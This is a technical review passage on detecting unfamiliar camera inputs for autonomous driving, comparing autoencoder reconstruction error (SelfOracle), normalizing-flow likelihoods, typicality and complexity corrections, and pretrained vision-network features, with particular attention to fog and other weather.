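The best-known reconstruction monitor for driving is SelfOracle, which is meant to predict that a car will soon crash or leave the road. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested it in a simulator made by the online school Udacity. They trained three driving networks and several autoencoders on laps of three tracks in sunny weather, then ran 72 two-lap simulations. Some repeated the sunny conditions, and the others added rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, or that cycle with one kind of weather. The weather and the light each varied between their extremes over 60 seconds.

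To set the threshold, SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that covers only positive numbers, to the errors on ordinary images. In one example the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of 15/392, or 0.038. Only 1% of ordinary images should have an error above 0.065. The monitor also averages the error over several images so that a single odd image does not trigger an alarm.

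An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came at least four seconds before the failure. The results below use a threshold intended to produce a false alarm rate of 5% in sunny weather. The false alarm rates refer to windows of about three seconds in which no failure was approaching.

| Method | Failures predicted | False alarms in added weather and darkness | False alarms in sunny weather |
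|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Simple autoencoder, one hidden layer | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Deep autoencoder, five layers | 56% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 4% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| DeepRoad, an earlier method | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

With a stricter limit of 1% false alarms, the variational version predicted 56% of failures and raised false alarms in only 0.2% of sunny windows. The convolutional autoencoder, a type researchers often choose for images, was almost useless, possibly because it rebuilt every image well, including the unusual ones.

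Even with the variational version at the 5% setting, only 28% of alarms in added weather and darkness came before a failure. Whether the rest were mistakes depends on what the monitor is for, since heavy snow is unlike the training data even if the car stays on the road.

Stocco and Calzana found that predictions made six seconds before a failure were nearly as good as those made closer to it. They warn against reading too much into this, because the simulated conditions were unusual for most of each drive. An alarm six seconds early may simply have been a response to the weather. None of that weather was in the autoencoder's training data, so the experiment provides no evidence about weather that is present in the data but rare.

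### Later tests

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested SelfOracle again in the same simulator. Two of the three researchers had helped create SelfOracle. The new tests separated severe conditions from milder rain, fog and snow, and added faulty driving networks that sometimes failed in sunshine. The table shows the share of failures that SelfOracle predicted.

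| Cause of failure | 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 100% | 96% | 89% |
| Milder weather | 98% | 91% | 62% |
| Faulty driving network in sunshine | 82% | 49% | 41% |

The last column matters most because the simulated car needs roughly three seconds to avoid a failure at 30 miles an hour. At three seconds, SelfOracle misses more than a third of failures in milder weather but only about a tenth in severe conditions. This fits the general pattern Schotschneider and colleagues describe, although here too the weather was new rather than rare.

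Grewal and colleagues also trained several copies of the driving network from different random starting points and used their disagreement as the score. With five copies, this method predicted 94% of failures on average, compared with 79% for SelfOracle, and processed an image in a fifth of the time. The score depends on the driving networks' outputs, so this method is not an input monitor.

SelfOracle did much worse when Yu, Feng and Elbaum tested it in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026). They retrained it on 125,969 images from a newer simulator that recreates scenes from real drives. The system under test was a large model that turns camera images into a written explanation and a planned path. SelfOracle's simple version flagged 3 of 9 unsafe plans and 16 of 91 safe ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The variational version flagged none of the unsafe plans and 3 of the safe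 ones. On another 15 unsafe plans, which came from hazardous or unusual scenes, the simple version flagged one and the variational version flagged two.

These numbers are small, and the test did not focus on weather. A model can also plan a turn into the curb from an ordinary image, an error that no input monitor could detect. Still, the results suggest that SelfOracle's success in the Udacity simulator depended heavily on drastic changes in appearance on three familiar tracks.

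Other scores may also work better for weather than reconstruction error does. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites comparative research in which two methods detected covariate shift better than variational autoencoders did. One was likelihood regret, which is based on how probable an image is, and the other used self-supervised learning, which needs no labels.

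### Why mild fog can lower the score

Fog blurs out leaves, gravel and other fine detail, which is exactly what autoencoders rebuild worst. It could therefore make an image easier to rebuild. The standard model of haze shows how:

foggy image = t × clear image + (1 − t) × uniform haze

Here t is the share of light from the scene that reaches the camera. It is 1 in clear air and 0 in fog that hides everything.

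Suppose the autoencoder is linear, meaning that a mixture of two images comes out as the same mixture of their rebuilt versions. The pixel errors then mix in the same way:

error in foggy image = t × error in clear image + (1 − t) × error in uniform haze

If the autoencoder rebuilds uniform grey perfectly, the last term is zero. Fog then multiplies each pixel error by t and the squared error by t². When t is 0.7, 49% of the squared error remains, so the monitor scores the foggy image as more normal than the same scene in clear air. With the gamma curve above, the average score would fall from 0.038 to 0.019, and d would be about −2. These figures illustrate what could happen and are not measurements.

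Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder can perfectly rebuild inputs far from all its training data, so autoencoders don't always rebuild unusual inputs worse than ordinary ones. A fully trained linear autoencoder keeps a limited set of patterns from its training data and perfectly rebuilds any combination of them, however extreme. For example, if every training image has two equally bright pixels with values between 0 and 1, one number is enough to encode them, and the autoencoder will rebuild a pair of pixels at 50 as perfectly as a pair at 0.5. Bouman and Heskes also found similar failures in experiments with non-linear autoencoders. Overall brightness varies a great deal in outdoor images, so an autoencoder could plausibly learn to rebuild a uniformly grey image.

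It may not do so perfectly, however. Let E be the average squared error on clear images and G the squared error on uniform haze. For a fully trained linear autoencoder, the average over the foggy versions of its training images is

t²E + (1 − t)²G

because the interactions between the two kinds of error cancel out on average. The next table gives this value as a percentage of E.

| t | G = 0 | G = 3E | G = 16E |
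|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (thin fog) | 81% | 84% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 76% | 193% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 100% | 425% |
| 0.3 (dense fog) | 9% | 156% | 793% |

In the middle column, the score falls in thin fog, returns to normal as the fog thickens, and rises above normal only when the fog is dense. A monitor like this would detect dense fog but miss thin fog, even if its training data included neither.

The derivation fails if the autoencoder cannot reproduce low contrast. The version of SelfOracle that Grewal and colleagues tested has a code of just two numbers, so it can produce little other than views of a sunny road. Given a foggy road, it would probably still produce a sunny one, and the difference would add to the error. The haze model is also too simple, because t falls with distance in real fog. Headlights create glare, and rain and snow add streaks and specks that are hard to reconstruct.

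Measured results mostly show higher errors in bad weather. In an example that Stocco and Calzana plot, the error rises moderately in light rain and crosses the threshold in heavy rain at night. In the most relevant test for fog, Procházková, Mikuláček and Štarha (2026, *Hybrid Contrast-Aware Fog Detection for Automotive Vision Systems*) trained an autoencoder on about 5,000 clear images from test drives and reached an AUROC of 0.91 on real driving images with and without fog. An AUROC above 0.5 means that foggy images usually scored higher than fog-free ones.

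Neither result rules out a dip in mild fog. One concerns rain rather than haze. The other, from Procházková and colleagues, gives a single figure for all fog, and they trained their autoencoder to preserve contrast as well as pixel values. Light fog does seem hard to detect by other methods. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) reports this for a detector that models ordinary images as a mixture of bell curves. It also reports that light fog did little harm to the networks that labeled each pixel of the scene. A test that plots a plain autoencoder's error against fog density is still missing.

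### Changing the score

If mild fog lowers the error, a monitor could catch some of it by raising an alarm when the error is unusually low as well as when it is unusually high. In the gamma example, 1% of ordinary images have an error below 0.0191. If fog multiplied every error by 0.49, an alarm below that value would catch slightly more than half of the foggy images. It would also flag harmless scenes with little detail, such as an empty road under a grey sky. It would not help at the density where the error passes back through its normal range, as it does at a t of 0.5 in the middle column above.

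Looking at many images together makes a drop in error easier to detect. *Self Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception* (2020) compares the distribution of reconstruction quality over a set of new images with the distribution over the training images. It measures the difference with the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, which grows whether the errors rise or fall. Detection is delayed while the car collects enough images.

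A monitor can also compare features of the two images, such as edges, instead of only their pixels. *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset of synthetic driving scenes in fog, illustrates why pixel error can mislead. Its tests ranked three defogging programs by how closely their output matched the clear image and by how well a network then detected vehicles. The rankings differed. One program produced images far from the clear originals but strengthened the contrast that the detector relied on.

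The autoencoder by Procházková and colleagues can combine its pixel error with errors in edges and local contrast. This should help if the autoencoder turns a foggy scene into one with normal contrast, because the edges in the two images will then differ. It would not help in the linear case, because fog weakens the edges in the original and rebuilt images by the same factor t, so the difference between them shrinks too.

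Pomerleau's correlation avoids the shrinking. He chose it because it does not change when an image becomes brighter or loses contrast, which can happen in familiar surroundings. In the idealised fog of the haze model, the correlation between the original and rebuilt images would be the same as in clear air, so fog, whether mild or dense, would neither lower nor raise the score.

Zeng and Liu (2023) instead give their variational autoencoder a degraded copy of an image and base the score on how far the network reduces the error. This could make the score depend less on how much detail the original image had.

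A monitor can also score how unusual the code is instead of scoring the rebuilt image, for example by measuring the code's distance from the codes of ordinary images. *Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images* (Mosin, Staron and colleagues, 2022) tested both kinds of score in 27 experiments on simulated highways, where the anomaly was the presence or absence of other vehicles. The best autoencoders reached an AUROC of 0.976 on one dataset and 0.993 on the other, but performance varied widely between experiments and depended strongly on colour.

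Bouman and Heskes doubt that codes are a reliable solution, because an anomaly can have a code close to those of normal data. In the linear example, fog might do this because the code of a foggy image is a mixture of the codes of the clear scene and uniform haze. If the haze is about as bright as an average image, its code may lie near the centre of the ordinary codes, and fog will move every image's code towards that centre. Very bright haze would move the codes away from the centre and be easier to detect.

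None of these changes deals directly with rare conditions. Bouman and Heskes cite several studies in which autoencoders learned to rebuild the anomalies in their own training data, so even a few foggy training images could make fog easier to rebuild. Ordinary training allows this because it lowers the error on the training data without keeping it high elsewhere. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes a training method that aims to make the error higher where training data are sparser. If it worked on driving images, fog that made up 0.2% of the training data could still receive a high score, but so could any other uncommon scene, including those the perception network handles well.

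### When the autoencoder and the perception network disagree

An autoencoder and a perception network learn different tasks, so they can fail on different images. Reconstruction error gives every pixel the same weight. A leafy hedge can produce a large error although it hardly matters for braking. A distant pedestrian covers only a few pixels, so the error barely changes if she disappears into the fog. *FogDrive* points out that fog can completely remove the traces of distant vehicles from an image, and what remains may be very easy to reconstruct.

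Grewal and colleagues make a similar criticism of SelfOracle, which is connected to the driving network only through shared training data. In their tests with faulty driving networks, the car left the road even though the sunny images were familiar and the autoencoder could rebuild them. SelfOracle predicted only 41% of those failures three seconds ahead.

Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of network often perform poorly under the same conditions. In *Self Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, greater mismatch went along with lower accuracy in a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, at least within a limited range of conditions. This helps in judging whether a network suits a new environment, but it does not establish that the monitor can identify the individual images the network gets wrong.

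Engineers can tie the autoencoder more closely to the task. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) does this for a simulated emergency braking system whose perception network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle. The autoencoder also learns to estimate that distance, which encourages its code to represent what matters for braking. It is still separate from the perception network, though, and could make different mistakes.

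Pomerleau's design links reconstruction to steering most closely, since the same internal values produce both the steering direction and the rebuilt image. He recognised that this forces the network to represent details irrelevant to steering, which could make it drive worse, but he saw no such effect in his tests. He suggested giving the two tasks separate internal values if this became a problem, but did not know whether the score would then still predict steering errors.

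## Estimating how probable an image is

Some monitors try to estimate directly how common an image is in the training data, which reconstruction error indicates only indirectly. They use a trained model of the probability density over images and raise an alarm when a new image has a low density. In principle, this method should suit rare conditions well, because the density should be low wherever training images are sparse, even if a few exist.

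In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) proposed a way to measure the novelty of an input and tried it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. He considered inputs unlike the training data an important source of errors, and he studied how this novelty relates to the reliability of the network's output. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes his rule, which sets a threshold so that, for example, 95% of ordinary inputs have a density above it and treats everything else as an outlier.

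The chance that a measurement falls within a narrow range is roughly the probability density there multiplied by the width of the range. A small enough region can therefore have a very high density and still contain almost no probability.

### How normalizing flows work

Researchers long doubted that anyone could learn a good enough density for something as complicated as photographs. Normalizing flows, a type of neural network, made it look feasible. A flow converts an image x into an equally long list of numbers z = f(x), and the conversion is reversible. Training adjusts f so that the numbers for ordinary images follow a standard bell curve. The density of an image then comes from the change-of-variables formula:

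log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log density of the converted image under the bell curve. The second accounts for how much f stretches the space around x, since stretching spreads the same probability over a larger volume.

The formula is easy to check with a single pixel. Suppose the pixel's brightness averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and f(x) = (x − 0.4)/0.1, which stretches distances tenfold. At a brightness of 0.4, z is 0, the bell curve has a height of 0.40, and the density is 10 × 0.40 = 4.0. At 0.6, z is 2, the height is 0.054, and the density is 0.54.

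Flows for whole images stack many coupling layers, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain in detail. Each layer splits the values into two halves, a and b. It leaves a alone and feeds it to a small neural network, which outputs a shift m(a) and a scale s(a). The layer then replaces b with

(b + m(a)) × exp(s(a))

This is reversible because a is still available to recompute the shift and the scale. The stretching term takes little compute because it is the sum of the scales. The next layer uses a different split, so every pixel eventually changes.

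### House numbers that look more normal than the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that the method could fail badly. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They trained another flow on FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives the average bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so fewer bits mean a higher density.

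| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, not used in training | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, not used in training | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

Both flows gave the unfamiliar images a higher density. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Flows trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, also gave house numbers a higher density. The same happened with variational autoencoders and with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from those before it. Averaging five flows did not remove the effect. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

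An alarm for low density would do much worse than chance here. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) later tested Glow on the same two collections in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* and measured an AUROC of 0.083. Raising the alarm for high density instead would work in this case but fail in others. Random noise, for example, had a lower density than the training images, and the low-density alarm detected it with an AUROC of 1.000.

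In one experiment, Nalisnick and colleagues moved all the pixel values in CIFAR-10 and SVHN images towards 128, the middle grey, and the density of both sets of images rose. Uniform grey haze reduces contrast in the same way, so a flow may well score a foggy street as more normal than a clear one.

### High density and typical density

A standard Gaussian distribution shows how an image can have a high density and still be extraordinary. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 values comes independently from a bell curve with a mean of 0, standing for middle grey, and a standard deviation of 1. The log density is

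log p(x) = −‖x‖²/2 − constant

where ‖x‖², the squared length, is the sum of the squared values. Over many images it averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 3,072), or 78.

Halving the contrast of an average image halves every value and divides the squared length by four, from 3,072 to 768. The log density rises by (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152, so a monitor that flags low densities raises no alarm. But a squared length of 768 is 29 standard deviations below the average, so this distribution would practically never produce such an image. Even a 5% loss of contrast would put the squared length almost four standard deviations below the average.

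The image with the highest probability density is uniformly grey. Random images almost never resemble it because many more images are far from grey than close to it. Nearly all random images lie at a distance close to √3,072, or about 55, from the grey image, and information theorists call this group the typical set.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test. They compute the average of −log p(x) over the training images, call it H, and raise an alarm when

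|−log p(x) − H| > ε

so that unusually high densities count against an image as much as unusually low ones. They set ε using ordinary images kept out of training. The test can also average −log p(x) over a batch of images before comparing it with H. It caught several of the pairs of collections that had defeated the low-density rule, but its success on the same pair varied drastically from one kind of model to another.

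A loss of contrast is harder to detect in real images than in the Gaussian example, partly because their contrast varies a great deal even in good weather. This widens the range of typical densities. Suppose the contrast of ordinary images follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25% of its average. Halving the contrast of an average image then moves it only two standard deviations from normal, compared with 29 in the Gaussian example. A monitor that flags both low and high contrast and accepts 95% of ordinary images would miss nearly half of the images whose contrast has halved.

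Fog can also reduce an image's contrast and add brightness in amounts that cancel out in the density estimate. In the simple Gaussian example, suppose each image is mixed half and half with uniform haze that is 1.73 standard deviations brighter than middle grey. The loss of contrast reduces the squared length to 768, on average, and the added brightness contributes another 2,304. The total is 3,072 again, so neither the low-density rule nor the typicality test would flag the image. But its average brightness is now 48 standard deviations above normal, so a simple range check on brightness would flag it.

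Kirichenko and colleagues note more generally that a typicality test cannot detect unusual data whose densities are distributed like those of ordinary data. They also object to testing in batches, because in most applications a batch will contain both ordinary and unusual images. This objection is weaker for weather on a road, which usually lasts for many images. But consecutive images from a car are nearly identical, so a batch of a hundred provides much less evidence than a hundred independent images would.

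### Why simple images get high densities

Typicality explains how a strange image can have a high density, but not why house numbers in particular do. Nalisnick and colleagues point to variance. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the variance is 11% to 21% lower in SVHN, depending on the colour channel. For flows that stretch space equally everywhere, an approximate calculation predicts that the collection with less variance gets the higher density, whatever the flow's parameters. When they trained such a flow, it gave house numbers the higher density.

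Serrà and colleagues propose complexity as a broader explanation. They took images of random noise, averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, and found that the density under a flow trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily until each image was a single colour. They also measured the complexity of images from twelve collections by their size after lossless compression, such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log density was stronger than −0.9. Compressed size would therefore detect unusual images about as well as the neural network does.

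Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high score means the trained model describes the image poorly compared with a general-purpose program. The table shows the AUROC for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unusual images | Density alone | Corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 |
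| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100, similar photographs of other objects | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction works less well when the unusual images resemble the training data. With a PixelCNN++ model, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.526 to 0.535, and for another collection of varied photographs it fell from 0.642 to 0.589.

None of these collections contains weather, and in fog the correction could make an image look either more or less unusual. Suppose fog reduces the model's description of a street from 3.4 to 2.6 bits per dimension and the compressed size from 4.5 to 3.4. The score rises from −1.1 to −0.8, so the foggy street looks more unusual than the clear one. If the compressed size falls only to 3.9, the score drops to −1.3 and the foggy street looks more normal. The direction depends on whether the missing detail reduces the compressed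 size or the model's description more, which can only be found by measuring.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blame the background. In their tests on FashionMNIST, the share of an image that was black background had a correlation of 0.85 with its log density. Handwritten digits have a lot of black background, so they scored as highly normal. Ren and colleagues therefore trained a second model on copies of the training images in which they had replaced randomly chosen pixels. This corrupts the objects but preserves the general statistics of the background. The new score is

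log p(x) under the original model − log p(x) under the background model

and a low value counts as unusual. The AUROC rose from 0.09 to 0.99 for digits against clothing, and from 0.095 to 0.93 for house numbers against CIFAR-10.

This remedy may make unusual weather harder to detect. Ren and colleagues count an image as unusual only if it belongs to an unfamiliar class, and a foggy street contains familiar classes. If fog mostly changes the general statistics that both models capture, the subtraction removes the evidence of fog along with the background. The remedy may still help detect rare content. Ren and colleagues observed that the clothing images with the lowest scores had rare patterns, such as striped dresses, even though they belonged to classes in the training data.

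Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the way flows compute. Training favours large scales s(a) in a coupling layer, but a large scale also magnifies b + m(a) and pushes the result away from the centre of the bell curve. The layer can avoid this penalty only if m(a) is close to −b, which means predicting one half of the pixels from the other. In the standard design, the two halves alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, so the layer can predict a pixel from its neighbours, which works for almost any smooth image. A flow trained only on images of clothing could also predict the missing pixels of handwritten digits.

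They tested the explanation by making such predictions harder. Splitting the image into top and bottom halves helped only partly, because the first layer learned to encode information about the top half in the bottom half, where later layers could use it. Restricting how much information could pass through each layer's small network worked better. The flow trained on clothing then gave digits a lower density than clothing, as it should, but a flow trained on celebrity faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces. Fitting flows to the features of a pretrained network instead of to pixels improved the results further.

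These explanations are largely compatible, because pixels are usually easy to predict from their neighbours in an image with low variance, a small compressed size or a large plain background. They suggest that a low-density alarm should respond well to conditions that add fine detail, such as sensor noise and perhaps heavy snowfall, but poorly to conditions that remove it, such as fog. Dense fog could therefore be harder to detect than faint noise.

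Lighting can also bias the estimate. *Robust Outlier Detection by De Biasing VAE Likelihoods* (2022) reports that a variational autoencoder trained on clothing gave its highest densities to images with many black pixels and its lowest to those with many intermediate greys. For images of a single shade, the bias followed a U-shaped curve. Such a model might score a night scene as very normal and a grey, foggy one as suspicious. In Glow, by contrast, moving pixels towards grey raised the density. Fog can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on the model.

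### Whether a better model would solve the problem

CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers, so a correct density for images of its kind should be close to zero at a house number. On this view, the flows' density estimates are wrong for images far from their training data, and Bishop's rule would work with better models.

Standard training does little to prevent such errors, because it rewards high density at the training images and controls density elsewhere only indirectly. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density model, another exists with the same values at every training image and arbitrarily high values at any finite set of other images, so both models get the same training score. Flows can tell the collections apart, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed by explicitly training them to assign lower density to the second collection. But an engineer who did this for fog would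 need to foresee fog and collect examples of it, and an input monitor is meant to catch conditions that nobody foresaw.

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) examines whether typicality or inaccurate densities are to blame, and its evidence makes the question harder to settle. Some energy-based models, which learn a density in another way, give the usual test outliers lower values than the training data. But experiments with the same models indicate that their densities can be inaccurate away from the training data, so passing the standard test does not prove that a model has learned the right density.

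Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect model would not be enough, because a density depends on how the data are represented. A camera's sensor, for example, measures the intensity of light, but the camera usually stores something closer to the square root of that intensity. Suppose the intensity u of a pixel has the density 2(1 − u) between 0 and 1. If the camera stores v = √u, the change-of-variables formula multiplies the density by 2v.

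| Pixel | Intensity u | Density of u | Stored value v | Density of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Brighter | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.5 | 1.50 |

The dark pixel has a higher density than the brighter one when measured by intensity, but only about a quarter of the brighter pixel's density when measured by the values in the stored file. Both densities are exactly correct, and the scene is the same in each case.

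Le Lan and Dinh describe an extreme case. Under weak assumptions, a reversible conversion can turn any distribution into a uniform one, where all inputs have the same density. A low-density rule then can't separate unusual inputs from normal ones, and the typicality test accepts everything. They conclude that developers must state what they consider unusual instead of relying on density to define it.

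Density can still be useful in practice despite this argument. An engineer has to choose some representation, and may find one in which bad weather reliably gets a low density, but that choice needs evidence to support it. The ratio used by Ren and colleagues partly avoids the problem, because converting the data to another representation multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The difficulty is then in choosing the background model.

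Newer models are still biased towards simple images. Many image generators use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images step by step. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that an image's complexity strongly affects the likelihood these models assign to it, especially the part that comes from the steps with little noise. It proposes another likelihood ratio to correct for complexity, which performs comparably to the best methods based on generative models.

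### A test on fog and rain

All of these experiments used small images of objects, faces, digits or clothing. *Monitoring perception reliability in autonomous driving* (Goyal, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a direct test on weather. Schotschneider and colleagues list this study under another of its authors, Hell. The perception network estimated the distance to objects in camera images from CARLA, a driving simulator, and DrivingStereo, a collection of images from real roads. The data included shifts due to fog and rain.

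Goyal and colleagues compared three scores. One was the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder trained on data similar to the perception network's. Another measured distances between learned features. The third was likelihood regret, which *Likelihood Regret* (2020) introduced for variational autoencoders because earlier corrections to the likelihood worked poorly on them. To compute the regret, the monitor goes on adjusting the part of the network that produces the codes, using only the image in question, and measures the improvement:

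regret = log likelihood after the adjustment − log likelihood before it

The regret should be small for a familiar image, because the first attempt should already be close to the best, and larger for an unfamiliar one, which has more room for improvement. A simple image tends to have a high likelihood both before and after the adjustment, so subtracting one from the other should remove much of the bias. The method requires a small training run for every image, and a car that receives ten images a second has a tenth of a second for each.

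Reconstruction error could not separate ordinary from shifted data in all of the scenarios. Likelihood regret and the feature-based score did "fairly well". This supports the idea that the raw scores are the problem and that a suitable correction can make a density model useful for weather. The success of the low-level statistical model in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* also supports this idea. A preference for low-level statistics makes it harder to recognise unfamiliar objects, but it could help with recognising fog.

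Goyal and colleagues also found that both successful scores correlated highly with the error of the distance estimates, a better result than the runway monitor achieved. But if fog raises the score and also makes the distance estimates worse, a mixture of clear and foggy images will produce a high correlation even if the score does not distinguish the foggy images the network gets wrong from those it gets right. The experiment also treats fog and rain as departures from the training data, so it does not show whether likelihood regret would stay high for fog that made up a small share of the training images. It might not, because an autoencoder that had already learned to encode a few foggy scenes would have less left to improve.

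## Comparing images through pretrained vision networks

Kirichenko and colleagues improved their flows by fitting them to the features of a pretrained network instead of to pixels. Some recent input monitors rely entirely on such features. They use a large vision network that somebody else trained on other data to turn each camera image into a feature vector, a list of roughly 500 to 1,500 numbers. Images that look alike or show similar things tend to get similar vectors. Engineers compute the vectors of the perception network's training images and model their distribution. The monitor raises an alarm when a new image's vector fits that distribution badly.

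A monitor that uses a pretrained vision network is still an input monitor, because the vision network exchanges no information with the perception network. It suits a manufacturer that buys its perception network from a supplier and cannot inspect its internals. Le Lan and Dinh's point that a density depends on how the data are represented still applies, so in practice the density depends on which vision network is chosen.

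The main test of the method on driving images comes from Keser, Orhan and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They compared 19 networks from four families:

- CLIP learned to match 400 million images from the internet with their captions.
- DINO learned from the photographs in ImageNet without using any labels.
- DINOv2 is a successor to DINO that learned from a much larger collection.
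- Grounding DINO is a detector that finds objects described in words. Despite its name, it is not a version of DINO. Keser and colleagues used only the part that processes images, in a smaller size (SwinT) and a larger one (SwinB).

### Scoring a feature vector

The simplest score is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors f and g point in the same direction:

cos(f, g) = (f · g) / (‖f‖ ‖g‖)

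Here f · g is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖f‖ is the length of f. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) leaves the score at 0.96, so it would not detect weather that weakened all the features by the same factor.

A monitor can average a new image's similarity to every training image, or compare the new image once with the average training vector. The first method can be as fast as the second, although Keser and colleagues consider it too slow for real-time use. Scaling each training vector to length 1 and averaging the scaled vectors in advance gives exactly the same score as the first method with a single comparison.

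Either version works badly if the training images form separate groups. Suppose half of them have the vector (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1). The average points halfway between, so a new image at (0.7, 0.7) has a similarity of 1 to the average, while every training image has only 0.71. The new image would score as more normal than any training image, even though it belongs to neither group.

A Gaussian mixture avoids this by describing the training vectors with several bell curves:

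p(f) = Σ πₖ N(f; μₖ, Σₖ)

Each curve k has a centre μₖ, a shape Σₖ and a weight πₖ, and the weights add up to 1. Two narrow curves at (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give an image halfway between them a density close to zero. Keser and colleagues choose the number of curves with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises every additional parameter. With 768 features, a single curve has almost 300,000 parameters, and nearly all of them describe its shape.

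They also fit a normalizing flow with the same kind of coupling layers as the flows for whole images. Features don't resemble their neighbours the way pixels do, which should remove much of the bias towards smooth images. Their fifth method, a one-class support vector machine, learns a boundary that separates the training vectors from the origin.

### Results for objects and weather

For most tests, the ordinary images came from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities, nearly all photographed in clear weather during the day. Keser and colleagues fitted each monitor to the training images and set its threshold to accept 95% of the validation images.

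They tested new objects separately from weather and light. One object test used real photographs of obstacles on German roads, such as lost cargo, taken in conditions similar to those in Cityscapes. The other used Cityscapes images into which a generative model had painted objects. For weather and light, they used Cityscapes images with artificial fog, rain or lens flare. They also used real photographs from *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), a dataset of Swiss roads in fog, rain and snow and at night.

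The table gives the miss rate at 95% acceptance for one network from each family, in each case with a flow.

| Unusual images | Grounding DINO (SwinB) | CLIP (RN50x64) | DINO (ViT-B/8) | DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Painted-in objects | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Light synthetic fog | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Denser synthetic fog | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
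| Synthetic lens flare | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Synthetic rain | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Real fog | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Real night | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Real snow | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Real rain | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Grounding DINO with a flow misses about a third of the images in light fog and none in denser fog, the same pattern as in the runway experiment. DINOv2's miss rate of 0.88 in light fog is barely better than the 0.95 expected from a monitor that raised alarms at random. In the earlier bell-curve example, a miss rate of 0.36 corresponds to a d of 2, and 0.88 to a d of about 0.5.

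Real rain is the hardest real condition for three of the four networks to detect, and CLIP misses it about as often as night. Keser and colleagues explain that the synthetic rain puts drops on the lens, while the ACDC images mostly show rain's effects on the scene, such as wet roads. A wet road under a grey sky changes the image much less than drops on the lens do.

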